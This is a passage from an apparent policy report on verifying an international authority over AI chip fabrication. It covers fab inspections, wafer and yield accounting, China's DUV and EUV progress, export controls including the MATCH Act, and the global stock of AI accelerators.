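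Sales and service records are a better guide, because they cover the machines that distinguish a leading-edge fab. ASML says it knows where all its EUV machines are, so inspectors could compare its list with what they find in the fabs. An order for spare parts that matched no declared machine would also justify questions. Records are less complete for DUV machines, which are more numerous and come from several makers. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that gaps in servicing rules and in checks after sale let Chinese fabs maintain restricted tools. Supplier records also would not reveal a machine that a state had built for itself.

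Governments can also watch trade in specialised materials. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports far above what a region's declared sites need, and Baker suggests monitoring the sales of companies that supply fabs. Such monitoring works best for goods with few makers and few other uses, such as the blank plates for EUV masks. It works badly for blank silicon wafers, because the industry uses millions of them a month and a few hundred more would not stand out.

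A secret fab would need experienced staff. If dozens of lithography and process specialists left TSMC or ASML within a few months for an unknown employer, an intelligence agency would have reason to investigate. Single departures show little, since engineers change jobs for many reasons, and tracking them all would invade the privacy of thousands of people. Insiders who come forward are more useful. Wasil and colleagues recommend protecting and rewarding them, and cite an American programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties resulting from the securities violations they report. They also suggest regular interviews with staff, because a government might stop its workers from contacting inspectors.

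The table compares a small centrifuge plant with a small secret chip plant. The entries for the chip plant are rough judgements.

| | Centrifuge plant for one significant quantity a year | Chip plant for one 10^26 FLOP run a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average power | About 30 kilowatts | Probably several megawatts |
| Main machines | About 5,400 early centrifuges, which a state can make itself | At least one advanced lithography machine, which very few companies can make, and a full set of other tools |
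| Material | About six tonnes of natural uranium | 720 silicon wafers, with masks and coatings that few companies supply |
| Traces outside the plant | Very little uranium | Chemical waste, but no radiation |

A hidden chip plant is easier to find than a hidden enrichment plant, mainly because it depends on foreign suppliers. Its size helps less, since a secret fab could be smaller than a commercial one. Purchases from foreign suppliers are the best evidence, so if a state made its own lithography machines and materials, other governments would have to rely on satellites, intercepted messages and informers.

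Inspectors need the right to visit suspected sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, which a member can request at short notice, and Baker proposes the same for suspected fabs. A visit could be decisive, because an EUV machine is too heavy to move quickly and its presence shows what kind of chips a site can make. The IAEA depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to choose which sites to inspect. A chip authority probably would too, which would give the states with the best intelligence a large say in whom it investigated.

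### Following wafers through a declared fab

Inspectors at an enrichment plant have to weigh and sample a gas and accept some error. Wafers come in whole numbers and carry individual marks, so a fab's accounts should balance exactly:

wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + increase in unfinished wafers

Inspectors would begin by comparing the number of blank wafers delivered to a fab with the number it had started processing, including the test wafers it uses to adjust its machines. Wasil and colleagues add that floor area and the number of lithography machines limit a fab's output. If one EUV machine can handle roughly 4,000 wafers a month, a fab with ten of them can't make many more than 40,000 wafers a month that need EUV.

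Next, inspectors can match a register of masks against the logs of the lithography machines. Each chip design has its own set of masks, so the match shows which design the fab printed on which wafers. Inspectors can also catch gross mislabelling with the naked eye, because a wafer holds about 600 phone processors but only 60 to 65 H100-sized processors.

When a wafer is finished, testers record which of its chips work. The working processors go to a packaging plant, where workers mount them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and each accelerator gets a serial number. Inspectors can compare the number of packaged accelerators with the fab's count of good processors and with the memory makers' deliveries. An H100 uses five working stacks, so anyone who secretly equipped a training run with 29,000 H100s would also have to account for 145,000 stacks.

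For fabs that might under-report their output, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, and permanently monitoring everything that enters or leaves. American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of missile plants in this way, but chips are much harder to spot than missiles. The 29,000 bare processors needed for a training run of 10^26 operations weigh about 43 kilograms, and the 720 wafers they come from fit into 29 standard carriers. Monitoring the gates is therefore useful only if there is also good accounting of the wafers and chips inside the fab.

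### How much a small error in yield could hide

Yield is the least certain number in these accounts, because it comes from the fab's own tests. If a fab reports a lower yield than it achieves, some working processors disappear from the accounts:

missing processors = wafers × processors per wafer × (true yield − reported yield)

Suppose a large fab finishes 30,000 wafers a month and 10,000 of them carry accelerators, with 62 processors on each. Its true yield is 65 percent, or about 40 good processors a wafer.

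| Reported yield | Missing processors a month | Equivalent in wafers | Time to reach the 29,000 for one 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 percent | 6,200 | 155 | 4.7 months |
| 63 percent | 12,400 | 310 | 2.3 months |
| 60 percent | 31,000 | 775 | 4 weeks |

Over a full year, a gap of 0.4 percentage points between actual and reported yields would be enough to hide the diverted chips. Yields often vary by more than that from week to week, so inspectors could not detect the gap from the reported figures.

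If the fab had to keep every rejected processor until inspectors had counted and sampled them, inspectors could detect good processors falsely reported as rejects. At a reported yield of 63 percent, the month's rejects should number 229,400. If the fab reported 12,400 good processors as rejects and then moved them off-site, the count will be short by that many. If they are still there, about one reject in 18 works, and inspectors who retest 54 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the reported yield were only 0.4 of a percentage point too low, they would need to retest about 265. Baker notes that random sampling finds violations quickly when the forbidden items are a fair share of the total.

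Defective chips can still be useful. Companies sell processors with faulty sections switched off, and a government might be able to use a processor that misses the maker's standard. Inspectors would therefore need their own definition of a useless chip. They would count every chip better than that as output and watch the fab destroy the rest.

The number of inspections looks manageable. Baker puts the IAEA's total at about 2,900 a year in 2019 and 2020, and visiting each of the ten or so leading-edge sites daily would require about 3,650 a year. The packaging and memory plants would add to this. Finding enough people who understand a fab's records would probably be harder than paying for the visits.

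### Whether a chip matches its approved design

An exact count of chips doesn't show whether each one matches its approved design. This matters if the authority relies on features inside the chip, such as a cryptographic key that identifies it or a circuit that reports its location. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines how someone could compromise a chip at any stage from design through manufacturing, and highlights the attacks that would do the most damage. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a hidden flaw introduced at the design, foundry or packaging stage can spread through an entire production run.

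Ilhan and colleagues evaluated existing countermeasures and found that none gives enough protection on its own. They recommend layering several, with the strictest assurance for the chips and processes where a successful attack would have the worst consequences. An authority that followed this advice might examine accelerators closely and phone processors only lightly. They also propose checks by neutral third parties and ways of sharing data that protect companies' secrets, which they argue could allow even geopolitical rivals to cooperate.

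To confirm that a foundry built a chip as designed, even neutral checkers would have to see the design, which companies such as Nvidia guard closely. Because states have laboratories capable of altering chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests a more modest aim when dealing with them, which is to ensure that tampering leaves evidence. Inspectors could find it later, for example by cutting open a sample of chips or comparing chips with a registry. The IAEA uses numbered seals on nuclear material for a similar purpose.

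*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates five measures at the manufacturing stage by how ready they are for use. A high rating means no technological hurdle remains, medium means the measure needs significant effort, and low means it has no working prototype.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Watching for the construction of new fabs | High |
| Shutting fabs down in a way others can verify | High |
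| Restricting equipment and materials | Medium |
| Surveillance and inspection of fabs | Medium |
| Confirming that new chips contain the required controls | Low |

The grades are preliminary, and the high grade for watching construction applies only to finding fabs, not to identifying which are leading-edge. The paper also outlines a moratorium on new AI chips, on the grounds that rival states could easily verify for themselves that production had stopped. This is convincing if the fabs close, because their power use would drop sharply. If they stayed open to make phone processors, inspectors would again have to check masks and wafers.

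### After the chips leave the factory

Accurate fab records are of limited use if nobody tracks the chips after they leave the fab. According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the American think tank CNAS, enough chips have probably been smuggled to China to significantly undermine American export controls.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow, hidden data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Inspectors would record each chip at a known starting point, such as the fab, then monitor it with cameras and visits or through a device on the chip that reports its location. The device would depend on a secret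 key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also considers which stage of this chain to govern. It says that strict governance of even one stage can be useful, which gives some support to starting with fabs. However, most of its proposals concern data centres, including special verification hardware and a jointly verified data centre that could check computations without exposing secrets. According to the paper, a few years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. An authority over fabs could give data-centre inspectors a reliable list of chips, but it could not tell them what the chips were doing.

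The AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to find 98.5 percent of existing chips under Plan A, even though no inspector watched those chips leave the fab. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that most are in data centres too large to hide, and that the two governments would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

Public researchers are still far from 98.5 percent. *How to Catch a GPU* cites work by the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, but identified the sites of only 15 percent. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with access to private sales records should do much better. But reaching 98.5 percent would also require resellers to have kept honest records and each government to search its own territory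 thoroughly, and nobody has tried this.

Even if the estimate is right, 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips would be missing, or about 300,000. If they were as fast as H100s, they could complete ten simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Alexander reports that the project expects a covert programme of that relative size to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Fab inspectors could not verify this claim, which is about how fast AI would advance with limited computing power.

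### What ownership adds to inspection

An owner's staff see a plant's purchase orders, repair logs and test results in their daily work, while visiting inspectors see only what the agreement entitles them to see. A treaty can narrow this gap by allowing inspectors to be stationed permanently in plants the international authority does not own. If TSMC, Samsung and Intel kept running their fabs under lease, its staff there would be resident inspectors even if the authority owned the machines.

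Control of ASML would make a clearer difference. Its engineers service the lithography machines and could collect their operating data, including how many wafer exposures each machine has made. If a process needs 20 EUV exposures per wafer, dividing the total exposures by 20 gives the number of wafers processed without relying on the fab's accounts. A treaty could require a private ASML to hand over the same data, but the company would then be informing on its customers.

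Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable today, but rules on data-centre computing as not yet verifiable. They argue that international institutions that pool resources usually give members enough information to show that nobody is misusing what they share. One of their examples is the European Coal and Steel Community, founded in the early 1950s to place French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Their argument supports joint ownership as a way to monitor declared fabs, but not as a way to find fabs outside the pool.

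For those plants, the main gain would come from the rule that only the authority may make advanced chips. Under inspection alone, a state may openly build and declare a leading-edge fab, learn to run it, then leave the agreement with a working plant. Under the rule, starting such a project is itself the warning that the consultants of 1946 wanted, and other states have the three to five years of construction to respond. The warning would be less clear than an unauthorised mine, since fabs for older chips would remain lawful and look similar until the machines arrive.

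Joint ownership helps detection mostly by making a ban on national leading-edge fabs easier to accept. A treaty could impose the ban without creating an international owner, and finding a hidden fab would be just as clear a warning. But states that still wanted advanced chips would have to buy them from whoever kept the existing fabs, and few would accept a ban on those terms.

An authority that sold chips or leased machines would also have a conflict of interest, because a diversion from its own plants would embarrass it and its managers might be slow to report one. The inspectors would need a separate budget and the right to report directly to member states. The neutral verifiers that Ilhan and colleagues propose could do this work, as long as the authority did not appoint them.

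## How the spread of fabrication would weaken the line

A fab is hard to keep secret mainly because its builders have to buy machines and materials from a few foreign companies. That protection would shrink if more countries could make advanced chips on their own. American allies are building new fabs with ASML's machines, while China is pushing older machines to make more advanced chips and developing its own machines. Engineers in several countries are also working on ways to print chips that might not need ASML's machines.

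### New fabs in allied countries

Governments in the United States, Japan and Europe have subsidised leading-edge fabs outside Taiwan. The table lists the main sites. Where production had not begun by early 2026, the table gives the company's planned date as of that time. Such plans often slip. Samsung first expected its Texas fab to run in 2024, and in 2025 Intel cancelled a leading-edge fab at Magdeburg in Germany.

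| Site | Company | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | TSMC | 4 nanometres, then 3 and 2 | Since late 2024 for 4 nanometres; 2027 for 3 |
| Chandler, Arizona | Intel | 18A, roughly a 2-nanometre process | Since late 2025 |
| Taylor, Texas | Samsung | 2 nanometres | Planned for 2026 |
| Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Samsung | 3 and 2 nanometres | Since 2022 for 3 nanometres |
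| Chitose, Japan | Rapidus | 2 nanometres | Planned for 2027 |
| Kumamoto, Japan (second fab) | TSMC | 3 nanometres | Planned for later in the decade |
| Leixlip, Ireland | Intel | Intel 4 and Intel 3, roughly 4 and 3 nanometres | Since 2023 |

TSMC has said that about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and finer chips will be in Arizona once it has built all the fabs it plans there. If TSMC kept 90 percent of the leading edge and left the rest of its capacity in Taiwan, the island's share of the leading edge would fall to about 63 percent. President Trump predicted in December that the United States would have almost half of all chip manufacturing by the end of his term (Neenan 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Half of all chips is a much bigger goal than 30 percent of TSMC's most advanced ones, and the fabs in the table would not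 achieve it.

None of these projects creates a second source of EUV machines. If an authority owned the machines and leased them out, its leases would cover the new fabs too, and inspectors would have a few more sites to visit. If it owned the fabs instead, it would have to buy more of them and satisfy more host governments. Countries with new fabs would also have less need for the guaranteed supply meant to attract members.

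Rapidus shows how quickly a newcomer can learn to run a fab. Japanese companies founded it in 2022. It obtained a 2-nanometre process from IBM and more than a trillion yen from the Japanese government, installed its first EUV machine in December 2024 and showed working transistors in July 2025. It has yet to show a good yield in volume production, but with this money and IBM's help it went from nothing to a prototype in three years, because it could buy the machines. This is another reason to reserve the production of EUV machines rather than the fabs.

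### How China makes advanced chips without EUV

Immersion DUV machines print 43-nanometre lines, so a fab that has only these machines needs multi-patterning to make the 15-nanometre lines of a 5-nanometre process. In the simplest form, the fab prints every other line, etches those lines into a hard film, applies a new coating and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. If the second exposure is slightly out of place, the lines are unevenly spaced and the circuit may fail.

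Another form of multi-patterning avoids that misalignment. The fab prints coarse lines, deposits a thin film on their sides and then removes the original lines, which leaves two narrow walls in place of each one. Doing this twice can turn 43-nanometre lines into lines of about 11 nanometres. But this produces only straight parallel lines, and the fab needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit.

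*The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the 5-nanometre process of SMIC, China's largest foundry, costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 percent. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (Hindustan Times, December 2026) reports that industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips from DUV machines at about 40 percent, against the usual 80. SMIC does not publish these figures.

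A simple model shows why extra steps are so costly. Suppose that each lithography step, with the etching and cleaning that follow it, spoils a fraction *d* of the chips:

yield = (1 − d)^steps

ASML's estimate, cited earlier, is that a 7-nanometre chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV alone. If each step spoils 2.5 percent of the chips, the yield is 80 percent with EUV and 42 percent without it. These yields match the insiders' figures closely partly by luck, because other steps also spoil chips and engineers count steps in different ways. But the calculation shows that extra steps can nearly halve the output even if each one spoils few chips.

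China has plenty of machines for this. By one estimate in Hindustan Times, its fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The American Enterprise Institute paper calculates that the 90 or so immersion machines China bought in 2024 alone could process several million wafers of 7-nanometre chips. That figure is a ceiling because it assumes the machines run almost without pause on advanced chips, and many of China's machines make cheaper chips for cars and appliances. Huawei reportedly wants 1.6 million processors in 2026. If each wafer holds 60 processors and 20 percent of them work, it would need about 133,000 wafers, so a shortage of lithography machines is unlikely to stop it.

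China's actual output of advanced chips is much smaller. The American Enterprise Institute puts China's capacity at 1 to 2 percent of the American-led supply chain's. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 accelerators in 2025, but most contained processors that TSMC had made before sanctions took effect. As that stockpile runs out, Huawei's shipments will better reflect what Chinese fabs can produce.

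Multi-patterning may also be near its limit. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. The Korea Herald reports that China claims capabilities close to 3 nanometres but that most of its advanced production remains around 7. If Dai is right, Chinese processors will fall further behind as TSMC moves to 2 nanometres and beyond, though China could still make more of them.

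### China's own lithography machines

In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began mass production of immersion DUV machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The company reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC. The unnamed source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) contrasts the five machines planned for 2026 with ASML's 130 a year.

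At 20 machines a year, China would need 17 years to replace the 340 it has imported. If output doubled every year after 2027, China would have made about 300 by the end of 2030. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase doubted that early machines would be good enough for volume production, which depends on accuracy and reliability over thousands of wafers.

China's EUV programme is less advanced. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. According to Reuters's sources, as summarised by Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the team finished the machine in early 2025. It filled most of a factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

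The project's methods resemble A. Q. Khan's, but on a much larger scale. The team includes former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. The team took parts from old ASML machines and bought used Nikon and Canon equipment at auction. About 100 young engineers take components apart and rebuild them while cameras record each step. The mirrors remain a serious weakness, because the Chinese institute that makes them is well behind Zeiss.

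In October 2026, the startup Langdao Silex made a more public claim when it exhibited an EUV light source in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its stated output as more than 15 watts, with 90 percent of its components made in China. The company did not switch it on at the show, and nobody has independently confirmed the figures. The company probably measured the power at the plasma, before the mirrors lose much of the light. ASML's supplier Cymer needed about six years to go from 11 watts to between 125 and 150, measured after that loss.

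A 15-watt source is far too weak for commercial use, but it could be more useful to a government. ASML's current sources produce roughly 500 watts. If a machine's speed were proportional to the power of its source, a machine with a full 15 watts would expose about 120 wafers a month, or 3 percent of the 4,000 that ASML's machines expose. It could expose the 720 wafers needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run in six months, or in a year and a half if only a third of the light were usable. These estimates assume that China could build a working machine around the source and achieve a normal yield, neither of which it has demonstrated.

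Most outside experts expect China's EUV effort to take a long time. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026), Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggests that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that export controls are futile. He says China claimed to have a DUV machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of its use in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results.

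ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors the same month that China still had a very long way to go, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc hé lộ “trái tim” của cỗ máy EUV*. His company has an interest in that view. Jacobs notes that Fouquet said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to reach a stage that its prototype turned out to have already reached. The experts are probably right about commercial machines, though a state could make do with worse ones.

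### Other ways of printing chips

EUV took 33 years to go from Kinoshita's first results to consumer products, so an alternative that is only now producing test patterns is unlikely to matter soon. Some alternatives would still depend on ASML, while others could make its machines unnecessary.

| Method | How it works | Evidence of maturity | Would it bypass ASML? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray lithography | Prints with light of a much shorter wavelength than EUV | Test patterns, but no commercial chips | Yes |
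| Free-electron laser | Uses a particle accelerator to make EUV light | Accelerators exist; no chip factory uses one as its source | Not by itself, because it replaces only the light source |
| Nanoimprint | Presses a patterned stamp into a liquid resin | Canon sells a machine; customers are testing it | Yes |

IBM and several Japanese companies worked on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s. X-rays are hard to focus, so the mask had to carry the pattern at its final size, which made the mask very difficult to produce. The industry kept improving ordinary optical machines instead. The American startup Substrate revived the idea in October 2025. It said that an X-ray machine driven by a compact accelerator could match the best EUV machines, and that it planned to run its own fabs. It published images of printed patterns but did not show a working chip.

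A free-electron laser sends fast electrons through rows of magnets that make them give off intense light. The American startup xLight wants to connect one to ASML's machines, and in December 2025 the US Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in the company. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on a related source that uses electrons in a storage ring, and they demonstrated the principle in 2021. A large accelerator might give China the bright light that Langdao Silex's source lacks, but China would still need mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

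Nanoimprint is the most mature because customers can already buy it. Canon began selling a machine in October 2023 and delivered one to a research institute in Texas a year later. Canon says the machine can print 14-nanometre lines, which would suit a 5-nanometre process. But the stamp touches the wafer, so a speck of dust can damage both, and aligning successive layers is difficult. Memory makers have shown the most interest, since a memory chip can switch to spare cells when some fail, whereas a single bad connection can ruin a processor. In August 2025 the Chinese company Prinano said it had delivered a nanoimprint machine of its own.

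Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a new method of making chips without today's huge fabs as speculative and unlikely in the near term. That seems right for large-scale production, but a treaty that reserved "EUV machines" by name would miss nanoimprint. Because SMIC has been testing a machine designed for 28-nanometre chips on 7-nanometre ones, the American Enterprise Institute recommends that export rules define lithography machines by measured performance, such as how accurately they align one layer with the next. A treaty would need a similar definition for the stage it reserved.

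### How fast a small producer could equip a training run

A simple formula gives a chip equivalent of breakout time for a state that already has a working fab:

months = accelerators needed / (wafers per month × chips per wafer × yield)

A fab that processes 5,000 wafers a month, with 60 processors per wafer and a 20 percent yield, makes 60,000 working processors a month. It would take about two weeks to make the 29,000 needed for a 10^26 FLOP run.

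| Advanced wafers a month | At 20 percent yield | At 40 percent | At 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| 500 | 5 months | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 5,000 | 2 weeks | 1 week | 4 days |
| 30,000 | 2.5 days | 1.2 days | 15 hours |

The times assume processors as fast as Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 910C has perhaps a third to half the speed and contains two processors. On those figures, a run needs 116,000 to 174,000 Chinese processors, which the same fab would take two to three months to make. The formula also leaves out the roughly three months that a wafer spends in the fab, so a state that switches a running fab to accelerators gets none for about that long.

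Poor yield is a weak barrier for a government. At a 20 percent yield, making the 29,000 processors takes about 2,400 wafers. If each wafer costs $29,000, which is 45 percent more than the $20,000 assumed earlier for TSMC's, the total cost is $70 million. TSMC's wafers for the same run would cost about $14 million. The difference would ruin a company that had to sell millions of chips in a competitive market, but it is small compared with the cost of a national AI programme.

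Huawei's target for 2026 is about 133,000 processors a month. If Chinese fabs reach it, roughly a month's output could equip a 10^26 run, and nine to 13 months' could equip a 10^27 run. An authority that excluded China would therefore already be too late to stop it from equipping a 10^26 run, unless another accelerator component were in short supply.

That part could well be memory. The number of finished accelerators depends on the scarcest component:

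accelerators per month = the smallest of (working processors, working memory stacks / 5, packaging capacity)

Each H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a state with 60,000 processors a month but only 50,000 stacks could finish only 10,000 accelerators. A training run on them would take almost three months instead of two weeks. Stacks are hard to make because one bad layer spoils the whole stack. If each of eight layers has a 98 percent chance of being good and properly connected, 85 percent of the stacks work. If the chance falls to 90 percent, only 43 percent work.

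American rules have restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024, and the main Chinese producer, ChangXin Memory Technologies, is years behind its Korean rivals. The American Enterprise Institute nevertheless ranks the processor as the hardest of the three parts to replicate, but the part that is hardest to learn to make need not be the scarcest in a given year. Packaging could also hold up production, though Chinese firms have long experience of its simpler forms. An authority could gain some time by controlling memory, though probably less than it would lose if China mastered EUV.

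### Whether export controls delay the spread

Governments now rely mainly on export controls to keep chipmaking concentrated. The most ambitious new proposal is the MATCH Act, which Republicans and Democrats introduced in April 2026. Senate Democrats say it would stop Chinese companies from using subsidiaries and front companies to avoid restrictions, and stop firms in allied countries from selling or servicing machines when American firms may not.

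The text of the US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) works in stages:

1. Within 60 days, officials list the equipment that China cannot make in sufficient quantity and quality. All immersion DUV machines are on the list automatically, along with the tools that make the vertical connections in memory stacks.
2. Allied governments have 150 days from the bill's passage to stop selling that equipment to China. They would also have to refuse licences to supply or service advanced fabs there, and any fab of SMIC, Huawei and three other companies. Officials can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
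3. If an ally refuses and diplomacy has failed, the United States applies the restrictions itself to foreign machines that contain American technology.

The sales ban would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China. The sponsors have also circulated a softer draft that would drop the automatic refusal of servicing licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April.

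In early December, Congress was still deciding whether to attach a bill restricting China's access to chipmaking tools to the annual defence bill. The Dutch government was lobbying against the restrictions. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that he was focused on making sure they did not pass (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

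Supporters can point out that the Netherlands blocked EUV sales to China in 2019 and that China still hasn't made a working chip with EUV. The American Enterprise Institute adds that DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often by ASML's own staff, so a servicing ban would gradually reduce what the existing machines can make. John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, argues in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market anyway.

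Opponents think a wider ban would give China a stronger reason to replace ASML. According to Zhang, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that a wider ban would speed up competing technology. Fouquet has said that Chinese customers have little motive to develop alternatives while they can buy from ASML. Hindustan Times reports that local suppliers' share of China's market for chipmaking tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. It also quotes a pseudonymous lithography specialist who expects Aishengna would respond to a servicing ban by hiring ASML's local staff and taking the machines apart to study them.

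Both effects are real, but a ban reduces output within months, whereas a domestic replacement takes years. The evidence on motive is mixed. China was subsidising its own chip industry long before 2019, but its EUV project and its recruitment of foreign specialists date from about the time of the Dutch ban, which suggests that the ban made a long-term ambition urgent. Seven years later, the ban has still harmed China more than the added urgency has helped it.

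The case for extending the ban to DUV machines is weaker. China already has hundreds of them and has begun to make its own, so a ban would deny it less. Buyers can also stockpile machines between the announcement of a control and its enforcement. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, while the Netherlands was still tightening its rules. The MATCH Act's grace period of up to eight months would give Chinese buyers another chance to stockpile, though the bill does require officials who want to extend the grace period to report what they have done to prevent this.

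Export controls are useful for establishing an international authority mainly if they give governments time to negotiate. They also make the negotiation harder, because each new ban reminds China that its suppliers have withdrawn access before.

### How many independent producers are too many

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, makes the broadest case for keeping chipmaking concentrated. He identifies 15 developments that could make it impossible for governments to halt advanced AI later, from smuggling to the release of a dangerous model, though he does not argue that they should halt it now. One of these developments is losing track of new chip production. He rates this as difficult to reverse, and continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse.

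Barnett argues that tracking new production is much easier than finding chips already sold, because so few fabs and suppliers are involved. He calls this concentration an asset that governments should preserve. At a minimum, he writes, they should let chipmaking equipment go only to places likely to comply with a future verification system. By that standard, a new fab in Arizona or Hokkaido does little harm. The advice is less helpful on China, which already has much of the equipment and whose compliance would be the main subject of any negotiation.

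He gives no number of producers at which control fails, and says nobody knows how much spread is too much. Governments may learn where the limit was only after passing it, he says, so he recommends acting early. This is reasonable as a precaution, but it would justify almost any restriction, and the restrictions have drawbacks. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, and Hindustan Times warns that a DUV ban would reduce their supply to makers of cars and electronics.

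A chip producer should be counted as independent only if it could keep producing for years without anything that others could withhold. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Rapidus would all have to stop leading-edge production if ASML and Zeiss cut them off, so an authority that controlled those two suppliers could count the four companies as one source. China is close to independence at 7 nanometres but still far from it at 2 nanometres.

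If every independent producer joins the authority, and each has the same small chance every year of leaving or cheating, the chance that all of them comply for ten years falls as their number grows.

| Independent producers | If each has a 0.5 percent chance a year of breaking the rules | If each has a 2 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent | 82 percent |
| 2 | 90 percent | 67 percent |
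| 3 | 86 percent | 55 percent |
| 5 | 78 percent | 36 percent |
| 10 | 61 percent | 13 percent |

The percentages are only illustrations, and real decisions would not be independent, because one country's departure would encourage others to leave. No number in the table marks a clear limit. The move from one producer to two matters more, for a reason not included in the table. While there is a single source, the authority can punish a violation by withholding machines and parts. Once there are two, this works only if both refuse to supply the offender, and it cannot work against a state that is one of the two producers.

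If the purpose is to prevent anyone outside the authority from making advanced chips, a single outside producer would defeat it. An authority meant to limit how many chips the world makes could tolerate a small outsider, because 1 or 2 percent of world capacity adds little to the total. Even if every producer joined, the number of members would matter. Two or three might still manage the stage of production reserved for the authority together, as Urenco's three governments did with enrichment. With more members, each would need to trust so many others that joint ownership would offer little more than inspection of national plants. Governments settled for inspection in the case of uranium, which more than a dozen states have enriched.

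China could become a second independent source of leading-edge chips around 2030 if the insiders in Shenzhen are right, or after the mid-2030s if Ahn is. It would then negotiate as a maker of EUV machines rather than a customer for them, and could demand the same veto that each of Urenco's founders received.

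## What existing chips and cheaper training do to control of new chips

Even if China and every other producer joined, a fabrication authority would govern only new chips. The accelerators that companies and governments already own would keep working after the fabs stopped. Developers also keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation, so the same chips can do more each year.

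### How large the stock is and how long it lasts

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. A million chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 therefore count as 2.3 million. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. The number of physical chips is similar. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025.

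Under the earlier assumptions, this stock could complete about 700 training runs of 10^26 FLOP simultaneously in 100 days if it were used for nothing else. Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, the largest in operation in May according to Epoch AI, had about 760,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish one such run in under four days.

The stock tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a more recent comparison, in which computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. The capacity that designers sell each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Most of the stock is therefore new. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the total even if no chip ever wore out.

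How long accelerators last is less clear. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. That interval reflects when newer chips became a better buy, not when the old ones broke. Epoch AI says the physical lifetime is disputed and thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service.

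Meta reported that faults in processors or their memory interrupted the training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s a little over 200 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been 8 or 9 percent a year. If production stopped, owners would also repair and keep chips that they would now replace. The 20 percent annual failure rate in the example below is therefore probably too high, which makes control of fabs look more effective than it would be.

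### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

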